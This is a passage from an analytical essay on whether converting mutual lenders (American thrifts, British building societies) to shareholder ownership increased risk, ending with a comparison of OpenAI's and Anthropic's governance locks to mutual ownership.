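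Another possible reason for the result is that Jahera and colleagues' three years of data after conversion probably fall almost entirely within a period when thrifts were protected from takeover. Cole and Mehran, in *The effect of changes in ownership structure on performance*, describe a federal rule that barred anyone from owning more than 10% of a newly converted thrift for three years without the regulator's approval. Managers' share options counted towards the 10%. The thrift could also write a stricter ban into its charter for up to five years. Congress protected managers from takeover so that they would support conversion, and it also wanted to stop insiders from buying up thrifts cheaply.

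The same rule may help explain why Cordell and colleagues found more risk at thrifts that had converted before 1980. The regulator introduced the 10% limit in 1976, so some of those thrifts had been subject to it. But a thrift that converted in 1979 was free of the limit by 1984 at the latest and could then face full pressure from shareholders for the rest of the decade, while one that converted in 1986 was protected for most of the remaining period.

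Cole and Mehran studied what happened when the protection ended, using 88 thrifts that had converted between 1983 and 1987. The largest stake held by any one officer or director rose from an average of 3.3% to 5.5%, and shareholder returns were better at thrifts where that stake rose more. The thrifts' returns beat the industry's by 8.7 percentage points a year during the protected period and by 11.8 points afterwards, a difference of 3.1 points that is not statistically significant. Cole and Mehran report an improvement of 14.1% a year, but this overstates the change because it is the return their regression predicts for a thrift that had only matched the industry beforehand.

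It is also unclear whether the higher returns came from better management or from more risk taken at the insurer's expense, and Cole and Mehran say their results can't distinguish the two. They included only thrifts whose shares had traded for at least seven years, so their sample omits any that took big risks and failed quickly.

Protection from takeover can't be the whole explanation for Jahera and colleagues' result. Schrand and Unal's thrifts took on more credit risk soon after converting, when many of them should still have been under the 10% limit. (New England's savings banks had a different federal insurer, so this rule did not cover them, and investors saw them as prime takeover targets.) By 1992 thrifts were also better capitalised than in the 1980s, and their supervisors were stricter. Jahera and colleagues' study is decent evidence that a healthy, well-supervised thrift could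 convert without much visible change in its first few years, but it provides little evidence about what happened later.

### The end of government rescues

The two periods also differed in government rescues, which effectively ended in February 1989, when President Bush announced the closure of the thrifts' insurer. The insurer had given financial help to nearly 70% of failed thrifts, including 158 in 1988. There were three rescues in 1989 and none afterwards.

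Sharma used mutuals as the comparison group because deposit insurance protected their owners under either policy, while shareholders now stood to lose everything. Besides shifting into securities, shareholder-owned thrifts cut their lending on apartment buildings relative to mutuals.

Larger shareholder-owned thrifts also became noticeably more careful than smaller ones after 1989. Sharma treats size as a rough guide to franchise value, so one would expect this pattern if owners had started to worry about losing a valuable business. The link between size and caution did not appear at mutuals.

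These results weaken any simple claim that conversion makes a firm reckless. Once the government had credibly withdrawn its help, the same owners became more cautious within about two years, even though the form of ownership had not changed.

Shareholder-owned thrifts again took more risk than mutual ones in the next housing boom, even though the rescues had ended more than a decade earlier.

### Who failed after the 2000s housing boom

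Balla and colleagues studied 1,160 thrifts that existed at the end of 2006, were at least five years old and had less than $10 billion in assets. They left out thrifts whose parent was a company or nonprofit in another line of business, since such a parent could support them. From 2007 to 2013, 65 of the 1,160 failed.

The table below gives medians for both types. It also shows mutual holding companies, American hybrids in which a mutual keeps control of a thrift while outside investors buy a minority stake. The 743 mutuals include these 67 hybrids.

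| | All mutuals | Mutual holding companies with outside investors | Shareholder-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrifts at the end of 2006 | 743 | 67 | 417 |
| Capital, share of assets | 11.4% | 10.6% | 9.2% |
| Home loans, share of assets | 49.6% | 45.5% | 34.5% |
| Construction and land loans, share of assets | 2.6% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| Asset growth, 2003–06 | 8.4% | 21.4% | 24.6% |
| Failures, 2007–13 | 17 (2.3%) | 1 (1.5%) | 48 (11.5%) |

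Shareholder-owned thrifts were five times as likely to fail as mutuals. Some of that gap could have come from where they were or what condition they were in, so Balla and colleagues used a probit model, which estimates how several characteristics together affect the probability of an event:

P(failure) = Φ(*a* + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …)

Each *x* is a characteristic, such as the thrift's capital or earnings in 2006, or the later fall in house prices in its home state. Each *b* is the weight that best fits the data. The weighted sum is a score, which Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns into a probability. Being mutual lowers the score by 0.431, a statistically significant effect.

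A thrift with average characteristics had a 2.47% chance of failing. Balla and colleagues estimated how much this would rise if every mutual were shareholder-owned. Their text gives 1.91 percentage points, but their table gives 2.09, which matches the model's coefficients. A probability of 2.47% corresponds to a score of −1.965. Since 64% of the thrifts were mutual, mutual ownership contributes 0.64 × −0.431 = −0.276 to this score. Removing that contribution raises the score to −1.689 and the probability to 4.56%, an increase of 2.09 points.

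By the same arithmetic, an otherwise average thrift had about a 1.7% chance of failing as a mutual and a 4.6% chance as a company. Controlling for their other characteristics therefore reduces the difference between the two types from fivefold to a little under threefold.

That adjustment may remove too much, because it covers construction lending, which shareholder ownership may have increased. If so, the model attributes to construction loans some failures that ownership helped cause, as Balla and colleagues recognise.

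Construction and land development was the only type of lending that predicted failure. A thrift's share of ordinary home loans did not, even though the crisis began in housing. Small thrifts seem to have suffered mainly through their loans to developers. Of the 81 thrifts with more than a fifth of their assets in these loans, 20 failed, almost a third of all failures. Among shareholder-owned thrifts, 16% had lent this heavily to developers, compared with only 2% of mutuals.

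The result is weaker in the large group of thrifts under the Office of Thrift Supervision, the main federal regulator. In that group, 12.7% of the shareholder-owned thrifts and 2.9% of the mutuals failed, but the effect of ownership was not statistically significant after adjustment for other characteristics.

### Risk added during the boom

Failure depends partly on luck, so Balla and colleagues also looked at the choices thrifts had made beforehand. They took the thrifts that existed at the end of 2001, when few did much construction lending, and measured how much risk each had added by the end of 2006. They controlled for size, capital, local house prices and supervisor.

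On average, construction loans rose by 2.6 percentage points as a share of assets, but the rise was about 1.8 points smaller at mutuals than at comparable shareholder-owned thrifts. Mutuals' total assets also grew by about 19 percentage points less over the five years, and fewer mutuals used brokered deposits. Mutuals also held more capital relative to the usual swings in their earnings. In a separate test covering 2007–13, the peak share of home loans that went bad was about 15% lower at mutuals than at comparable shareholder-owned thrifts.

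Many thrifts disappeared before 2006, which could distort these results. Other firms took over about a third of the shareholder-owned thrifts but only 4% of the mutuals. When Balla and colleagues corrected for this, the differences in construction lending and growth remained, but the difference in cushion size was no longer significant.

Ownership also poorly predicted what any one thrift would do. Many shareholder-owned thrifts stayed cautious while a few mutuals did not, and all the characteristics in the comparison together explained only 5% of the variation in how much construction lending thrifts added.

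Balla and colleagues compare mutual thrifts with shareholder-owned ones, but they don't follow individual thrifts through conversion. A shareholder-owned thrift in their data might have converted in 1986 or never have been mutual. They show that the difference between the two types outlasted the unusual conditions of the 1980s, but the evidence that conversion itself adds risk still comes mainly from the earlier studies.

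### Mutual holding companies

Since 1987, American mutuals have been able to raise money from investors without giving up control. In the usual arrangement, depositors own a mutual holding company and elect its directors. The mutual holding company keeps a majority of the shares in an intermediate holding company, and outsiders can buy and trade the rest. The thrift itself becomes a company, and the intermediate company owns all its shares. This is the closest American parallel to an AI lab whose founding body keeps control while outsiders invest.

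The outside investors create a conflict over dividends. Suppose they own 30% of a thrift that earns $10 million. If the thrift pays out everything, they get $3 million and the depositors' mutual holding company gets $7 million. The mutual holding company usually waives its dividend, however, so the thrift can pay the outsiders $3 million and keep the other $7 million. The outsiders also own 30% of the money the thrift kept, which is worth another $2.1 million. Unless regulators require an adjustment, the mutual holding company has a claim on $4.9 million instead of $7 million.

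*Mutual Holding Companies*, a study of dividend policy at these hybrids, treats this transfer as a conflict of interest between depositors and the new shareholders, and notes that the regulator reversed its position in 2000. Balla and colleagues cite later work finding that payouts changed when the regulator changed how hybrids had to account for waived dividends. Keeping majority control therefore did not by itself protect the depositors' share of the profits.

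The record on safety is better. Only one of the 67 hybrids failed between 2007 and 2013. At the 11.5% failure rate of shareholder-owned thrifts, about eight would have failed, and the chance of one or none failing would have been about 0.3%, assuming independent failures. Balla and colleagues found no significant difference between the hybrids and other mutuals, though with only one hybrid failure, a test has little power to detect a difference.

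The hybrids grew almost as fast as shareholder-owned thrifts, but with more capital and about half as much construction lending. Part of their success may reflect which mutuals chose the hybrid structure. Some thrifts used it only as a first step towards full conversion.

If the hybrid structure itself helped, a likely reason is that outsiders couldn't buy control. A hybrid could pay its managers in shares, so they might still have gained from a higher share price. But a minority investor who wanted faster growth or riskier loans couldn't replace managers who refused, unless the mutual holding company agreed.

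## Selection, deregulation and the mutuals that failed

The American record suggests that shareholder ownership makes lenders somewhat riskier, but that doesn't show that ownership explains what happened to the ten British societies. They already differed from other societies before they converted, conversion freed them from legal limits as well as changing their owners, and cheap market funding arrived soon afterwards. Several societies that stayed mutual also failed or needed rescue. Ownership probably still mattered, but less than the fate of the ten suggests.

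### The societies that chose to convert

In the three years before conversion, the typical converting society got 75% of its funds from retail savers, compared with 79% at the mutuals that Shiwakoti and colleagues used for comparison. It also earned more from sources other than interest, such as fees. Comparing these gaps with those in the five years after conversion gives a rough idea of how much of the later gaps selection explains.

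| Gap between the median converted society and the median mutual | Before conversion | Five years after | Share of the later gap that already existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail share of funding (lower at converts) | 4.1 points | 8.7 points | 47% |
| Loans per £100 of deposits (higher) | £7 | £14 | 48% |
| Home loans, share of commercial assets (lower) | 1.6 points | 8.6 points | 19% |
| Non-interest income, share of all income (higher) | 1.9 points | 6.3 points | 31% |
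| Capital, share of assets (lower) | 0.6 points | 0.8 points | 76% |

About half of the difference in funding already existed while all the societies were still mutual, which is similar to the proportion in Simons's figures for New England's savings banks. Most of the difference in lending appeared later. These proportions are approximate because the later medians include fewer of the converts.

Subtracting the early gap removes the effect of selection only if the gap would have stayed the same without conversion, and it might well have grown. A board that already planned to borrow heavily and move beyond home loans had a good reason to convert, and in that case the plan caused the conversion.

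Bradford & Bingley's members voted to convert against the board's advice, so its managers' ambitions are unlikely to have caused the conversion. Its later failure fits the ownership explanation, as does Nationwide's restraint after its own members rejected conversion. Britannia does not fit, because its members also voted to stay mutual, yet it took on so much risk that its regulator later concluded it could not have survived alone. Bradford & Bingley's move into specialist lending also weakens the explanation, because it began before the vote.

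### New owners and new rules on the same day

All ten converted societies gained new owners and new legal freedom on the same day, so no analysis of the ten alone can separate the effects of the two changes. Other cases come closer to doing so.

Parliament and the regulator also loosened the rules for societies that stayed mutual. In 1990 these societies got 18% of their funds from wholesale markets. By 2009 the typical figure was around 30%, according to industry evidence in the Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis*. Mutuals used some of their new freedom but stayed well below the 50% limit. American thrifts are the opposite case, because their owners changed and the rules did not. Most studies found more risk after the thrifts converted.

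British evidence on unit trusts, which are funds that pool savers' money to buy investments, suggests the same thing. Shinozawa (2007), cited by Shiwakoti and colleagues, found that mutual firms ran these funds more cautiously than shareholder-owned firms did. The limits on building societies' borrowing and lending can't explain this difference, because it concerns how fund managers invest.

The law mattered more for Northern Rock, whose growth depended on having no statutory limit on its funding. The law's effect on HBOS is less clear. HBOS entered 2008 with £248 billion of wholesale funding and £243 billion of retail deposits, a wholesale share of 50.5%. That is almost exactly the ceiling for a building society, though the law may define wholesale funding differently from HBOS's accounts. The limit on lending would have constrained HBOS more than the limit on funding. In 2008 its corporate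 division lost £6.8 billion, while its retail division made a profit of £1.3 billion.

The regulator also enforced some of the mutuals' caution. Nationwide's chief executive, Graham Beale, told the Treasury Committee that societies typically kept about 20% of their funds in cash and other liquid assets because that was roughly what the regulator required. A society holding that much could cope with a period when markets would not lend to it, whatever its managers' attitude to risk.

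### Cheap funding arrived after most conversions

Nine of the ten societies converted between 1995 and 2000, so the years after conversion were also the years when British lenders of all kinds turned to the markets for funding. Household debt rose from 112% of income in 2000 to 168% in 2007, while the share of income that households saved fell from 9.8% to 7.1% (Casu, 2015, *An Analysis of the Relative Performance of UK Banks and Building Societies*). Lenders that wanted to meet the demand for loans had to find money outside savings accounts.

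The retail share of funding fell in the comparison groups too. Between the three years before conversion and the five years after, it fell by 8.0 percentage points at the converted societies, 3.4 at the mutuals and 4.1 at the large banks. The general trend therefore explains about two fifths to half of the converts' fall, and conversion, or something that came with it, explains the rest.

Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation for the biggest risks, which came later. HBOS's debt securities rose from £112 billion in 2003 to £231 billion in 2007, six to ten years after Halifax converted. Ownership could still be the cause despite this delay, because the societies that floated in 1997 had up to five years' protection from takeover, which ran out in 2002 at the latest. Under either explanation, we would expect risk to rise in the mid-2000s, so we can't use the dates to choose between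 them.

Nationwide was large enough to borrow in the same markets, so its restraint is some evidence that ownership mattered. Beale said societies used wholesale money mainly to hold liquid assets and funded most home loans from retail savings.

### Dunfermline

Dunfermline Building Society, founded in 1869, was the largest in Scotland, with more than 350,000 customers. It set up a commercial property lending business in 2002. According to the Scottish Affairs Committee's *Dunfermline Building Society* (2009), these loans grew from £112 million in 2004 to £628 million in 2008.

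The society also bought £467 million of mortgages from two American-owned lenders, GMAC and Lehman Brothers, between 2004 and 2006. Most were buy-to-let or self-certified. GMAC was the finance arm of General Motors, so this mutual and the converted Bradford & Bingley had both bought similar loans from the same group.

Dunfermline's commercial lending stayed within the legal limit of 25% of its lending business. Commercial loans were 16.7% of its total assets at the end of 2007, or about 21% of its lending business if a fifth of its assets were liquid, as was typical. Its former chief executive said four or five other societies had as much commercial lending or more. Bridging & Commercial's *FSA allowed failed mutual to increase commercial property book five-fold* cites KPMG data showing that seven of the fifteen largest mutuals increased their commercial property lending by at least 15% between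 2006 and 2007.

Dunfermline's directors had no shareholders to satisfy, but its former chairman, Jim Faulds, told MPs that the society "had to compete with Northern Rock", whose offers he could not understand. The board believed that members wanted the society to remain independent, and that it would have to merge unless it found new sources of income. The wish to remain an independent mutual was therefore a reason to take risks here. Faulds admitted that members did not know the risks of commercial lending.

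Dunfermline also spent £31.4 million on a failed computer project and wrote off £9.5 million, which cut its 2007 operating profit from £11.5 million to £2 million. By March 2009 it expected to report a £24 million loss for 2008. The authorities moved its savings, branches and ordinary mortgages to Nationwide, put its social housing loans into a bank owned by the Bank of England, and left the commercial loans and purchased mortgages to administrators.

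Faulds thought Dunfermline could have survived with help. The government considered putting in capital, but HM Treasury concluded that the society earned too little to pay for it. Having no shareholders may have reduced the pressure to take risks, but it also left the society with few ways to recover.

MPs on the Scottish Affairs Committee thought the Financial Services Authority had failed to give clear warnings. MPA's *FSA rejects Dunfermline accusations* reports the regulator's reply that it had warned the whole sector five times between 2003 and 2008 about the quality of its lending. In a letter to the Chancellor, the regulator's chairman, Turner (2009), argued that it would be inappropriate to impose a tighter cap on commercial property lending than Parliament had set. The statutory limit prevented the most extreme lending, but it may also have discouraged supervisors from intervening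 earlier.

### The societies that stronger ones absorbed

Four small and medium-sized societies needed rescue mergers in December 2008, the most mergers in any month since April 1987. Cheshire and Derbyshire joined Nationwide, Barnsley joined Yorkshire, and Catholic joined Chelsea. Beale said of Derbyshire that "the risks were beyond the capacity of the balance sheet". Scarborough joined Skipton in the same period to avoid difficulties.

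A merger of this kind can hide a failure. The stronger society's reserves absorb the losses, savers keep their accounts, and no share price falls to alert anyone. Counting only nationalisations and public rescues would therefore make mutuals look safer than they were.

### Britannia and the Co-operative Bank

Britannia was the second-largest building society when it merged with the Co-operative Bank in August 2009. *Failings in management and governance* (Kelly, 2014) reports that conventional home loans made up about half of its lending. The rest included £3.7 billion of corporate loans, largely on commercial property. The legal minimum for home lending did not prevent this because it was based on the type of property securing a loan, not the borrower's risk, so unconventional mortgages could count towards it.

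The Co-operative Bank was a company, but it belonged to the Co-operative Group, a mutual owned by its customers. The bank wanted Britannia's branches and savers, and it made only cursory checks on Britannia's corporate loans. It allowed £284 million for future losses on those loans, but by June 2013 it had recognised losses of £802 million, more than a fifth of the original loan book.

Britannia was already weak before the merger. It reported a profit of £43.7 million for its last seven months, but that included a one-off gain of £57.9 million from buying back its own debt and merger costs of £26.9 million. Without those two items, the profit would have been about £12.7 million. The regulator had put Britannia on a watchlist without telling it, and in 2011 told the Co-operative Bank that Britannia would not have survived without the merger. The Bank of England's *Independent Review of Co-operative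 Bank Supervision* later found that the authorities had approved the deal mainly to prevent a loss of confidence in building societies.

In June 2013 the Co-operative Bank announced that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. Losses on Britannia's commercial property loans were the largest cause, but the bank had also abandoned an expensive computer system, mis-sold insurance and planned its capital badly. Britannia's former chief executive, who ran the merged bank until 2011, maintains that the property loans were in reasonable condition when he left. Kelly considers this irrelevant, because the bank would never have held loans so far outside its normal limits without the merger. He also notes that the bank's mutual ownership prevented it from raising money by selling shares.

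### How many mutuals disappeared

All four converts that were still listed when the crisis began lost their independence. Of the ten large mutuals in the study by Shiwakoti and colleagues, four had also lost their independence by 2010. Portman and Derbyshire merged into Nationwide, Chelsea into Yorkshire, and Britannia into the Co-operative Bank.

That makes eight losses among fourteen lenders. If ownership had no connection with which eight they were, the chance that all four converts would be among them is

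(8 × 7 × 6 × 5) / (14 × 13 × 12 × 11) ≈ 7%

This is suggestive, but it would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The calculation also counts an orderly merger and a nationalisation as the same event. The converts' failures were worse, since three of the four needed emergency state help, whereas most of the lost mutuals merged with other mutuals.

The total number of building societies fell by about a quarter, from 59 in 2007 to 44 in 2014. It has barely fallen since, and the Building Societies Association (2026) counts 42. Part of one converted society, Bristol & West, returned to the sector for a while when Britannia took over its branches and direct savings business in 2005. Britannia itself needed a merger four years later.

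Casu finds that building societies had steadier earnings and higher z-scores than banks. A z-score is the number of typical swings by which a lender's profits would have to fall to wipe out its capital. A lender with capital of 5% of assets, a normal return of 0.4% and typical swings of 0.2% has a z-score of (5 + 0.4)/0.2 = 27. The Building Societies Association commissioned the work and had an interest in the result, but the finding agrees with the American evidence. The Treasury Committee also judged in 2009 that societies had generally run a safer business.

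### Risky mutuals between the wars

British building societies had taken large risks once before, when they could not convert into companies. In *The Paradox of Success*, Samy (2011) studied their lending from 1880 to 1939 to test whether mutuals were as cautious as economists such as Rasmusen would predict. Before the First World War they mostly were. Societies were small and local, knew their borrowers, and rarely lent more than 75–80% of a property's price, but in the 1930s the large ones abandoned that limit.

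| Society | Median loan as share of price, 1880–1913 | Median, 1930s | Loans above 90% of price, 1880–1913 | Loans above 90%, 1930s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-operative Permanent (large) | 80% | 91% | 8% | 54% |
| Northern Counties (large) | 81% | 89% | 4% | 21% |
| London Grosvenor (small) | 85% | 82% | 37% | 21% |
| Newcastle Portland (small) | 87% | 75% | 29% | 8% |

All four were mutuals, so ownership can't explain why the large ones became riskier while the small ones became more careful. Samy attributes the small societies' caution mostly to their isolation. Large societies were opening branches across the country and competing for the same customers, many of whom were wealthier than the traditional saver and quicker to leave. In the 1920s, members of large societies withdrew nearly 20% of their share capital each year, while members of small societies withdrew no more than 10%.

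These savers moved their money to get a better return, so the threat of withdrawal pushed managers towards riskier lending, although in theory it restrains lenders.

Managers also gained from growth, because no English law limited directors' fees in the way Rasmusen's model assumes. The fees rose closely with a society's size, and at Abbey Road, which later became part of Abbey National, they were eleven times as high in 1935 as in 1920.

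Mergers also let some directors and officials profit from a mutual's accumulated reserves without any conversion. When the Brighton & Sussex society took over five smaller ones, 29% of their reserves and undistributed profit went to directors and officials as compensation, and only 18% to the members. The directors of one of the five, Wrexham, received about 61 years' salary.

After war broke out in 1939, arrears rose sharply at the large and medium-sized societies. Of the borrowers with distressed loans made by large societies in 1932–38, 42.5% owed more than they had originally borrowed, compared with 13.1% before the First World War. At small societies the figure stayed at about 25%. Samy concludes that many of the large societies' borrowers could never have afforded their loans.

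That goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because the war itself disrupted people's incomes, and a borrower only a few years into a loan has repaid little and can easily end up owing more than the original amount. Samy also acknowledges that arrears were probably low compared with the total number of mortgages. The evidence that lending standards changed is more convincing than the evidence of losses, although only four societies have figures for both periods.

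The episode also weakens the idea that some societies are permanently more reckless than others. The Co-operative Permanent, which loosened its lending most, later renamed itself Nationwide.

Competition of this kind returned in the 1980s. *The recent evolution of the UK banking industry* describes how banks entered home lending and ended the cartel that had restrained prices among mortgage lenders. That pressure reached all the societies before most of the ten converted, so it can explain why mutuals such as Dunfermline took risks, but not by itself why the converts changed more than the others.

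### Life insurers

Many American life insurers have also changed from mutual to shareholder ownership, but researchers have mostly studied whether they became more efficient. Shiwakoti and colleagues describe two studies with conflicting results. Erhemjamts and Leverty (2010) found that efficiency improved at insurers that demutualized between 1995 and 2004. Jeng, Lai and McNamara (2007) found no improvement in performance at insurers that had demutualized before 1995. Both findings could be right, since the insurers converted in different periods and perhaps for different reasons.

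Neither result establishes whether demutualization makes insurers take more risk. An insurer might cut its costs and keep the same investments, or become more profitable by choosing riskier ones. The insurance studies suggest that the consequences of demutualization depend on when and why a firm does it, which is a reason to be cautious about applying the building societies' record to any other industry.

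### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare firms that were equally keen to convert, where something close to chance decided which of them did. Members' votes could in principle provide this, because a society where 76% of savers approved should be much like one where 74% did, but only the first would have the three-quarters majority it needed. Britain had far too few close votes for this comparison, and Bradford & Bingley converted after a vote that fell well short of that majority.

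The test would also have to change the owners while keeping the rules the same, and follow every firm through both a boom and a slump, including firms that disappeared in mergers. Spain meets one of these conditions, that the rules be the same. Shiwakoti and colleagues cite work showing that its savings banks and commercial banks offered the same products and that the law did not restrict the savings banks' lending. American thrifts come closest overall, but the ones that converted still chose to convert.

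In Britain, the retail share of funding fell by 4.6 percentage points more at the converted societies than at the mutuals. New owners, new legal freedom and the managers' existing plans all contributed to that difference, so the effect of ownership alone is probably smaller. The typical converted society never used much of its new legal freedom, so its modest change more likely came from the new owners and the managers' plans.

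Shareholder ownership therefore seems to have made lenders moderately riskier on average, but it is a poor guide to which ones failed. Dunfermline and Britannia got into serious trouble as mutuals, within the legal limits, through loans that their managers chose to make or buy. The experience of the interwar societies suggests that mutuals are least cautious when their managers profit from growth and their customers can easily go elsewhere, and both conditions can arise without conversion.

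## How the controls on OpenAI and Anthropic compare with mutual ownership

When a building society converted, its members lost all control of it. OpenAI and Anthropic each kept a body that has power over the board and the job of protecting the mission, so conversion removed less control. The people who would bear the worst risks from AI also had less control to lose, because they never owned either company.

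### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have separated the nonprofit from the business and left the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let a revised plan go ahead after OpenAI made 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers who had opposed the first plan, compares the old structure, that plan and the outcome.

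| | 2019 to October 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the mission comes before profit | Always | No such priority | On safety and security decisions |
| What the nonprofit controls | Management of the business | Nothing beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Choice of directors; safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit's financial claim | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | About 26%, plus a warrant |
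| Who governs artificial general intelligence | The nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit | No special right for the nonprofit |

The 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, and Not For Private Gain (2026) put it at close to $200 billion the following September. The warrant will give the nonprofit an undisclosed number of additional shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the nonprofit for favouring speed when the public might need caution. The target is not especially demanding, though. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of 10^(1/15) − 1 ≈ 16.6% a year. If the nonprofit still holds the same number of shares, the gains up to September 2026 have cut the rate needed over the remaining years to about 14%. The concern about speed is therefore probably overstated, but the nonprofit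 does gain financially from the company's growth.

The nonprofit controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% stake. Only Class N shares carry the power to appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC also needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell or merge important assets, amend its governance guidelines, issue more Class N shares, create another class that votes on directors, or change its charter to the Class N holder's disadvantage. Without these approval rights, the PBC could leave Class N in place but make it ineffective by giving the same powers to someone else.

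Shareholders' only power over the directors is to remove them by a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If that means two thirds of all shares and the nonprofit votes its 26% against a removal, the other shareholders need about 90% of the remaining shares (66.7/74). If new share issues diluted the nonprofit to 15%, they would need about 78%. The nonprofit would then choose the replacements. Not For Private Gain still objects to the power, because shareholders could use it against directors who seem too attached to the mission. The power is a poor way to take over the board, but it might still influence a director who wants to keep the seat.

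The most unusual term requires the directors of OpenAI's PBC to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, though on most questions they balance it against shareholders' interests. This is stricter than the duty of Anthropic's directors, who have to balance several interests on every question.

It is hard to know which decisions the strict duty covers. The duty applies to everything the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) does, so a decision to release a model clearly counts. But OpenAI has not published its interpretation of "safety and security". Not For Private Gain criticizes the duty for not explicitly extending to lobbying, and it is also unclear whether the duty covers the budget for safety research. The limits on building societies were much easier to check because they were percentages.

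The Safety and Security Committee can make OpenAI reduce a risk before releasing a model. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the committee can also halt a release that OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow. Not For Private Gain notes that an unpublished document from September 2024 apparently sets out the committee's powers in more detail.

The SSC's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board, but he may attend every PBC board meeting and receives the same information as its directors. In September 2026 he was still the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board, although the agreements required a second such director by late October. So when the PBC asks the nonprofit for approval, nearly the same people make the request and decide on it. The agreements address this overlap partly by requiring annual training in the two sets of duties. A building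 society's board also proposed its own conversion, but it then had to persuade the members.

The attorneys general are an outside check and can take OpenAI to court if it breaks the agreements. The nonprofit must also give them 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own Class N rights. The notice gives them time to object but no power to veto the change.

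Two older safeguards became weaker. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology used to exclude artificial general intelligence, so the nonprofit was free to keep such a system off the market. Those rights now include it. In its Charter, a published statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building such a system first. The PBC has adopted the Charter as its guiding principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that the promise isn't in the certificate of incorporation, where it would have to be to bind the company legally.

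### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's lock depends mainly on who elects the directors. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but at most 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
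| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including elections for the other board seats | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters | No |

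OpenAI's Class N shares carry control of the board, while Anthropic's shares of the same name carry almost no votes.

According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, including the extra shares the underwriters had an option to buy. They paid about $93.5 billion in total for roughly 7% of the company. The buyers cannot outvote the founders on anything. A fund manager who wants Anthropic to release models faster can complain or sell, but cannot vote the directors out. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that Anthropic was asking its existing shareholders to approve this arrangement before the listing.

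*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes limits on the founders' power. If most of the founders cannot agree how to use the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, which leaves the decision to ordinary shareholders. New share issues cannot dilute the Class F share, but it lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders still at the company, so five would have to leave. The LTBT's share has no expiry date.

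The LTBT has five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Four of the seats had occupants in late October 2026:

- Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, is the chair.
- Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank.
- Ben Bernanke is a former chairman of the Federal Reserve.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

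Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they influence the company mainly by choosing directors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the LTBT to run Anthropic once enough founders leave, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

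The LTBT's majority is a majority of the authorized seats, some of which may be empty. The business ethics professor Kingston points out that the trust's appointees became a majority on April 14, 2026. One director resigned in May. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, counted three directors from the trust, three others and an empty seat that was the trust's to fill. The chief executive could break a tie. For several months, the trust had a right to a majority, but its directors could have lost a vote if all the other directors opposed them. The trust could have fixed this at any time by filling the seat.

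### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms for doing so. Later accounts disagree about who has this power.

In June, Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that a supermajority of investors could end Anthropic's trust and remove the directors it had appointed. Later, loops found no such power in the certificate of incorporation that Anthropic amended in September, and concluded that any way to override the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. The certificate did allow the trust's share to become ordinary stock, but only with the trust's consent. Mowshowitz, working from the October prospectus, reports that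 the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

The only percentages in these accounts come from Longterm Wiki's automated summary of an earlier certificate. According to that summary, changing the provisions on the trust required either 75% of the voting stock held by founders or 85% of the total voting power. These thresholds may no longer apply, because the listing created new classes of shares with new votes.

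The exact figure matters less than whose consent is needed. Outside shareholders hold less than half of the general vote while Class F lasts, so they cannot reach any supermajority of that vote unless the founders agree with them or are deadlocked. If Mowshowitz is right, the people who can set the trust aside are Anthropic's founders and staff.

That makes it a different kind of lock from the one that has kept the remaining building societies mutual. The charity clause left new members with a vote on conversion but took away their payment for approving it. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake, but the founders and employees who can apparently overrule them own shares, and would gain from doing so if the trust were holding down the share price. They may well care more about safety than a scattered public would, but then the lock depends on their continuing to care, when it is meant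 to hold even if they stop.

### The comparison with building societies, part by part

| | Converted building societies | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the residual claim | Members before, shareholders after | Shareholders, including the nonprofit with about 26% | Class A and Class N shareholders |
| Who bears losses beyond the owners' money | Uninsured savers, other financial firms, taxpayers | Creditors and the public | Creditors and the public |
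| Who can vote the lock away | Members, if the board proposes it | The nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorneys general | Founders and employees together, according to Mowshowitz |
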